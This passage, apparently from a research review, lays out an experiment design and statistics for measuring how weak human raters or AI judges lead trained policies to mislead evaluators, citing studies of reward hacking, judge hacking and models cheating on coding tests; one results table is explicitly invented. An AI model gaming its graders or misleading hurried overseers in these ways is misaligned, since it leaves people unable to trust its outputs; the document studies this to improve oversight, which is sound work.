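The coding result holds up better. The grader ran each program on two real tests, which gave accurate but incomplete evidence of whether the program worked. The policy received the full description for about two thirds of the problems. When Chandna and colleagues tested the supplied starting model on their best reconstruction of the APPS data, it scored 35%, similar to the figure in the original study.

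They ran only this check and the measurements of text length, so nobody has shown what would happen without the limits. They suggest that the cap on program length may have encouraged dense code. Separate helper functions take up space, and a program that stops halfway usually earns nothing, which could help explain why the trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions. Missing instructions may also have led the policy to add branches for cases that the full description would have ruled out.

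Even so, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the coding effect. The oracle comparison supports their judgment. Wen and colleagues also trained a coding policy to pass all the tests, and its false positive rate rose far less. If that policy had the same limits on its input and output, as seems likely, the limits alone cannot explain the 18-point rise. The limits may still have made the other policy more likely to exploit the two easy tests.

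An analyst could partly check this without another training run by recomputing the false positive rates from the existing human verdicts, using only problems whose full descriptions fitted within the limit. If this removed about a third of the roughly 100 shared errors, the margin of error would be about 16 points either way, which an 18-point rise would barely exceed. The policy would also still have learned from shortened problems during training, and only a new run could correct that.

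## Putting together a design that isolates the raters

Wen and colleagues compared policies before and after training, and Chandna and colleagues repaired the reading setup without using human raters. Neither study shows how much of the harm came from weak raters. To measure that, an experimenter can train copies of one starting model, each under a grader that makes different mistakes, then have both hurried and unhurried people judge every resulting policy.

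### One task with four graders

The experiment can use two-option questions about long stories that are newer than the model's training data. The readers who supply the gold labels should take no other part in the experiment. The policy, a model with about 8 billion parameters, receives the full story, writes an argument and then chooses an option.

The starting model first answers several thousand questions. Each answer gets four labels:

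- a verdict from a weak rater, who has three minutes to decide whether the chosen option is right
- a verdict from a strong rater, who comes from the same pool and has no time limit
- the gold label
- a copy of the gold label with random errors, as frequent as the weak raters' errors

The experimenter randomly assigns people to the weak or strong group, so the groups differ only in how much time they have. The random errors should match the weak raters' error rates separately for right and wrong answers. If weak raters approve 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the experimenter flips 30% of the labels for right answers and 40% of those for wrong answers.

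The experimenter trains three reward models of the same size, one each on the weak, strong and randomly flipped labels, and also gives each model the story. Three policies each train on one of these reward models. The fourth trains directly on the oracle reward, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the wrong one. All four policies start from the same weights and train on the same questions for the same number of steps. An experimenter who can't afford thousands of hurried judgments could have a small model imitate the weak raters, but would need to check that it makes mistakes on the same items.

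New people from the pool then evaluate outputs from the starting model and the four trained policies. Half of these evaluators have three minutes per output, and half have no limit. Each evaluator sees a random mix of right and wrong outputs from all five policies without knowing which policy wrote each one.

### What each comparison shows

The false positive rates in this table are invented. They cover only questions that all five policies get wrong.

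| Policy | Timed evaluators | Untimed evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 15% |
| Trained on the oracle reward | 43% | 16% |
| Trained on strong raters' labels | 46% | 17% |
| Trained on gold labels with random errors | 48% | 18% |
| Trained on weak raters' labels | 58% | 21% |

Comparing only the first and last policies would show an 18-point rise with timed evaluators. Of that rise, 12 points are the oversight effect, which is the difference between the policies trained on weak and strong labels. The other 6 points would have appeared with strong raters too, and 3 of those appear even with the oracle reward, perhaps because training made the answers longer.

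The policy trained on weak labels also misleads timed evaluators 10 points more often than the policy trained on random errors. Both sets of labels contain the same number of mistakes, which suggests that the difference comes from which answers the weak raters got wrong. But some of it may arise because people tend to reward a clear argument even when they judge carefully, whereas gold labels don't depend on the argument.

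A fifth training run, using a reward model trained on error-free gold labels, could help separate these causes. Suppose timed evaluators approve 44% of the resulting policy's wrong answers. Adding random errors to the gold labels then raises the rate by 4 points, to 48%, while replacing strong raters with weak ones raises it by 12. The 8-point difference between these increases is a better estimate of the effect of error structure, because each comparison keeps the source of the labels (people or the answer key) the same.

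Evaluators with a time limit approve 58% of the wrong answers from the policy trained on weak labels, while those without one approve 21%. Giving people more time therefore exposes most of the errors that hurried evaluators miss.

### Difference-in-differences

A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts one difference from another to remove whatever the two have in common. In the invented example, it can show how much of the oversight effect depends on the evaluators being in a hurry:

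(58 − 46) − (21 − 17) = 12 − 4 = 8 points

Weak oversight adds 12 points when evaluators are hurried and 4 when they are not, so careful checking removes 8 of the 12 points.

The answer depends on the scale. In relative terms, weak oversight raises the false positive rate by almost the same amount with timed evaluators (26%) as with untimed ones (24%). Percentage points are more useful to a developer who wants to know how many wrong answers will get through. The relative figures are a reason not to conclude that careful readers are immune to whatever the policy has learned.

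The same calculation helps when different people evaluate the two policies. Suppose the experimenter tests the policy trained on strong labels in a separate campaign, with more lenient evaluators who approve 46% of the starting model's wrong answers and 52% of the trained policy's. Comparing 58% with 52% would give an oversight effect of only 6 points. Subtracting each campaign's own starting rate recovers the 12 points:

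(58 − 40) − (52 − 46) = 18 − 6 = 12 points

If the same people judge all the policies on the same questions, the starting rate cancels out and a simple subtraction is enough.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI judges. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy's responses to the same test prompts. A growing gap between their scores is treated as evidence of reward hacking. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount can't cause this growth. However, the method doesn't remove a bias that changes with the policy. If evaluators are lenient only towards long answers, and one policy's answers have grown longer, that leniency will still affect the result.

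### Experiments with AI judges

Some 2026 experiments use parts of this design, with AI models in place of human raters. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The reward came from one of eight AI judges, which saw the solution but not the correct answer. Wang tested 12 pairings of trained model and judge, with two to four training runs each, and included a control in which the reward came from the correct answers.

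In all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance rates, the judges accepted more of the policies' answers after training. Accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points on average. In one accepted solution, every step is right until the final sum, which gives 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

In the control, rewards based on the correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, give or take about 4, so the judges were probably the reason it had failed to improve under them. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points from correct rewards, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the judges may have had little to do with them. But its accuracy fell from 33% to 9% and 2% under two of the weakest judges, while it ended at 32% with correct rewards, so those judges do seem to have caused the drops.

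Wang also provides some evidence that error structure matters. Before training, two judges were about equally good at telling the larger policy's right answers from its wrong ones. Late in training, one accepted 99% of wrong answers and the other accepted 91%. The first had also become easy to exploit earlier in training. The judges came from different model families, so we can't tell which difference between them was responsible.

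*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) varies the judge used in training and evaluates the resulting policies with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some training judges reasoned before scoring and others didn't, but policies trained against either kind ended up with nearly the highest possible scores from their own judges. The stronger judge found severe reward hacking only in the policies trained against judges that didn't reason. Its scores for the other policies rose slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a shorter experiment would have missed most of the improvement. Because the stronger judge is also a model, these policies may have become better or may have found a style that both judges score highly.

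In their mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues checked that the judge was weaker than the policy by having the judge solve the problems itself. The policy began slightly below the judge's level and soon passed it. The same could happen in an experiment with people, where raters who are strong enough at the start of training may be weak by the end. The experimenter should therefore also test both groups of raters on outputs from the finished policies.

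### Why two oracle-trained policies gave different results

In two studies, people evaluated policies trained only to be correct, and the results seem to conflict. Wen and colleagues found that this training did little to mislead their evaluators, but Kirchner and colleagues found that it made mathematics solutions harder for hurried raters to judge. There are several likely reasons for the difference.

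Kirchner and colleagues report raters' overall accuracy, while Wen and colleagues focus on approvals of wrong answers. The two results could be compatible, at least in reading, because the readers who often answered "unsure" about the oracle-trained policy may also have rejected many right answers, which would have lowered their overall accuracy too.

The reward also affected different parts of the output in the two tasks. In mathematics, the policy worked through the problem before answering, so training could reinforce any habit that led to more right answers, including solving the problem several times. In the reading task, the policy chose its option before arguing for it, so a different argument could not earn more reward. An experimenter could test this explanation by training one oracle policy to argue first and another to answer first.

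Programs differ from both because evaluators can run them. A programmer may be able to test a program without understanding it, but Kirchner and colleagues' raters had to follow the reasoning without even a calculator. The coding policy also had a tight limit on length. The mathematics policy's solutions kept growing until, at about 8,000 steps, they reached the maximum length and its accuracy dropped sharply.

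The choice of problems may have widened the gap further. Kirchner and colleagues left out problems on which all 128 attempts were right or all were wrong, about a third of the total. This removed the problems the policy solved every time and kept those it solved unreliably, which gave raters the most trouble. The average decline might have been smaller if they had sampled problems in their natural proportions.

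The oracle arm in the proposed experiment therefore needs both timed and untimed evaluators, and the experimenter should report how often they approve both right and wrong answers.

### What could spoil the comparison

A policy that lacks the information it needs can't become much more accurate under any grader, as the shortened stories in the reading study showed. To check for this, the experimenter can save the exact text the policy receives and have a strong model answer the questions from that text alone. The oracle arm provides a second check, because if accuracy doesn't rise even with perfect rewards, flat accuracy under weak raters is not evidence against the raters.

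Accuracy scores can be misleading because they depend on how the answers are generated. After 50 steps of training against one judge, the scores of Wang's two policies had risen by 13 and 23 points when answers were sampled at random, as in training, but had hardly changed when the policies always chose the most likely next word. Most of the gain came from random samples becoming more like the answers the policy was already likely to give, and something similar happened with correct rewards. The experimenter should measure accuracy on outputs generated in the same way as those the evaluators see.

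The policies may also change by different amounts in the same number of steps, for example because noisy labels can slow learning. Researchers usually measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two versions assign to the same text. The experimenter can compare policies after equal numbers of steps and again at equal KL divergence. Equal steps should be the main comparison, because moving further may be one of the effects of a weak grader.

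Longer outputs leave hurried evaluators less time to check each claim. Comparing outputs of similar length would show whether length explains the oversight effect. The unadjusted result still matters, since writing at length may be how the policy misleads people. Outputs that reach the length limit should be counted separately, because graders can treat them oddly. One of Wang's judges accepted 97% of the wrong answers that stopped at the limit.

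A result from one model may not hold for another, even within the same family. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models of different sizes to answer or refuse questions about images. In one test, they rewarded a single refusal phrase and penalised everything else. With an algorithm called DAPO, a stronger model classed 67.2% of the outputs as reward hacking when the policy had 2 billion parameters and 45.5% when it had 8 billion. With GRPO, the figure stayed between 48% and 53%. Testing only the smallest model would have made DAPO look far more vulnerable than GRPO, but at 8 billion parameters it did slightly better. The policies and the judge were all Qwen3-VL models. For the proposed experiment, repeating the weak and strong arms with a second model family is probably more valuable than adding another kind of grader.

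Yao and colleagues also separate failures that training creates from those the starting model already had. They take the questions on which the trained policy earns more reward than the starting policy and measure the share of the trained policy's outputs that are reward hacking. In several settings, reward hacking was more common on these questions than across all outputs, so the gains in reward were concentrated on bad outputs. The proposed experiment could make the same comparison for wrong answers that evaluators approve.

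Random ordering spreads the effects of practice and fatigue evenly over the policies. Because the starting model does not change, including its outputs throughout every session also shows whether the evaluators do, for example by approving more of its wrong answers in the last hour than in the first. For the training raters, the main safeguards are equal numbers of labels from each group, sessions of similar length and a record of when each person judged.

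Filtering raters for skill can undermine the experiment. Suppose 40 weak raters supply 250 labels each, and the experimenter discards the ten least accurate raters. The weak group loses 2,500 of its 10,000 labels, and the rest come from the people who coped best with the time limit. If the strong group loses only two people, the policies will be trained on different amounts of data, and the gap in competence will be smaller than planned.

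It is safer to screen everyone with a separate test before assigning them to groups, and to replace dropouts from the same pool. The same applies to evaluators, because those who happen to judge more outputs from a very misleading policy will look less accurate, and removing them would hide the effect. Dropping raters who do no better than chance, as Kirchner and colleagues did, is reasonable if the experimenter fixes the rule in advance and also reports the result with everyone included.

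### How many judgments and training runs

Suppose the experimenter wants to distinguish false positive rates of 45% and 55%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of wrong outputs that evaluators must judge for each policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.55, the formula gives about 390 judgments per policy.

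It assumes that every judgment is independent. But some people are more lenient than others, so 20 verdicts from one person contain less information than 20 verdicts from different people. If each person gives m verdicts and the correlation between them is ρ, the experimenter should multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 verdicts per person and a correlation of 0.05 between verdicts from the same person, the multiplier is 1.95. If different people judge each policy, this raises the requirement to about 760 judgments per policy, or 38 people. If everyone judges both policies, a lenient person raises both rates and much of the correlation cancels out, so the requirement may be closer to 390. Planning for 760 is still safer, because people may also differ in which policy misleads them.

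Collecting several verdicts on the same output increases the required sample size. If three people judge each output and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier rises by 2 × 0.3, to 2.55, and the required sample size rises to about 1,000. Using more questions with one verdict each avoids this increase, but the false positive rates are calculated only on questions that all the policies get wrong. If those are 15% of the questions, finding 760 of them takes a pool of about 5,000.

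Collecting more judgments cannot make up for having too few training runs. Two runs with the same labels can produce different policies, because chance affects which answers the policy tries. In one of Wang's pairings, one run took 51 steps to reach the point where the judge accepted half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. Two other runs took about 90 steps, and the fourth had not reached that point after 150. If each grader had trained only one policy, chance variation between runs could have looked like a difference between graders.

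Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, show how to take this into account. They trained a language model on coding problems that it could pass by cheating, and measured how far this led to misbehaviour elsewhere. In some runs, they first trained the model on documents that portray such cheating as acceptable. Misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the runs with the documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the runs without them. Jose and Stastny used a permutation test, which regroups the runs in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. The nine runs can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and only the real split gave so large a difference, so the p-value was 1/126, or about 0.008.

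The test treats each run as one observation, however many outputs the experimenter scored. With three runs in each of two groups, a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.10, even if the groups don't overlap at all. With four in each, the minimum is 0.03.

Four runs may still be too few to detect a moderate effect. Suppose the false positive rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. With one run per grader, this variation alone gives the difference between graders a margin of error of 14 points either way. Detecting a 10-point difference with about 80% power would take roughly ten runs per grader and 1,500 judgments of wrong outputs, spread evenly over the runs. If each run used as much compute as the re-examination's full-story runs, the 20 runs would take about 480 GPU-days.

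The difference-in-differences calculation needs even more data because it combines the uncertainty in four rates. In the invented example, detecting the 12-point oversight effect with timed evaluators takes about 270 independent judgments per policy. Detecting the 8-point difference between timed and untimed evaluators takes about 980 per policy from each group.

Evaluators must see correct outputs too, or they will learn to reject everything. With 760 correct and 760 incorrect outputs from each of five policies, the timed evaluations alone would take 380 hours, compared with 150 for Wen and colleagues' whole human study. Evaluating only the two policies trained on weak and strong labels would take about 150 hours, not counting any extra training runs. An experimenter with little money should probably start with those two policies and spend what is left on more runs.

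### A checklist for published results

- Did the policies start from the same weights and train on the same questions, with the same algorithm and budget?
- Did the weakened raters supply the training labels, or did they only evaluate the finished policies?
- Did the policy and the grader receive the information they needed, according to the code or saved inputs?
- Was there an oracle arm, and did accuracy rise in it?
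- Did anyone recheck a sample of the gold labels?
- Does the study report how often people approved right answers as well as wrong ones?
- Did the policies' outputs differ in length, and did untimed evaluators judge them too?
- How many training runs did each grader have, and does the statistical test count runs or only judgments?
- Did the researchers decide which raters to exclude before seeing the results?
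- Has anyone repeated the result with another model family?
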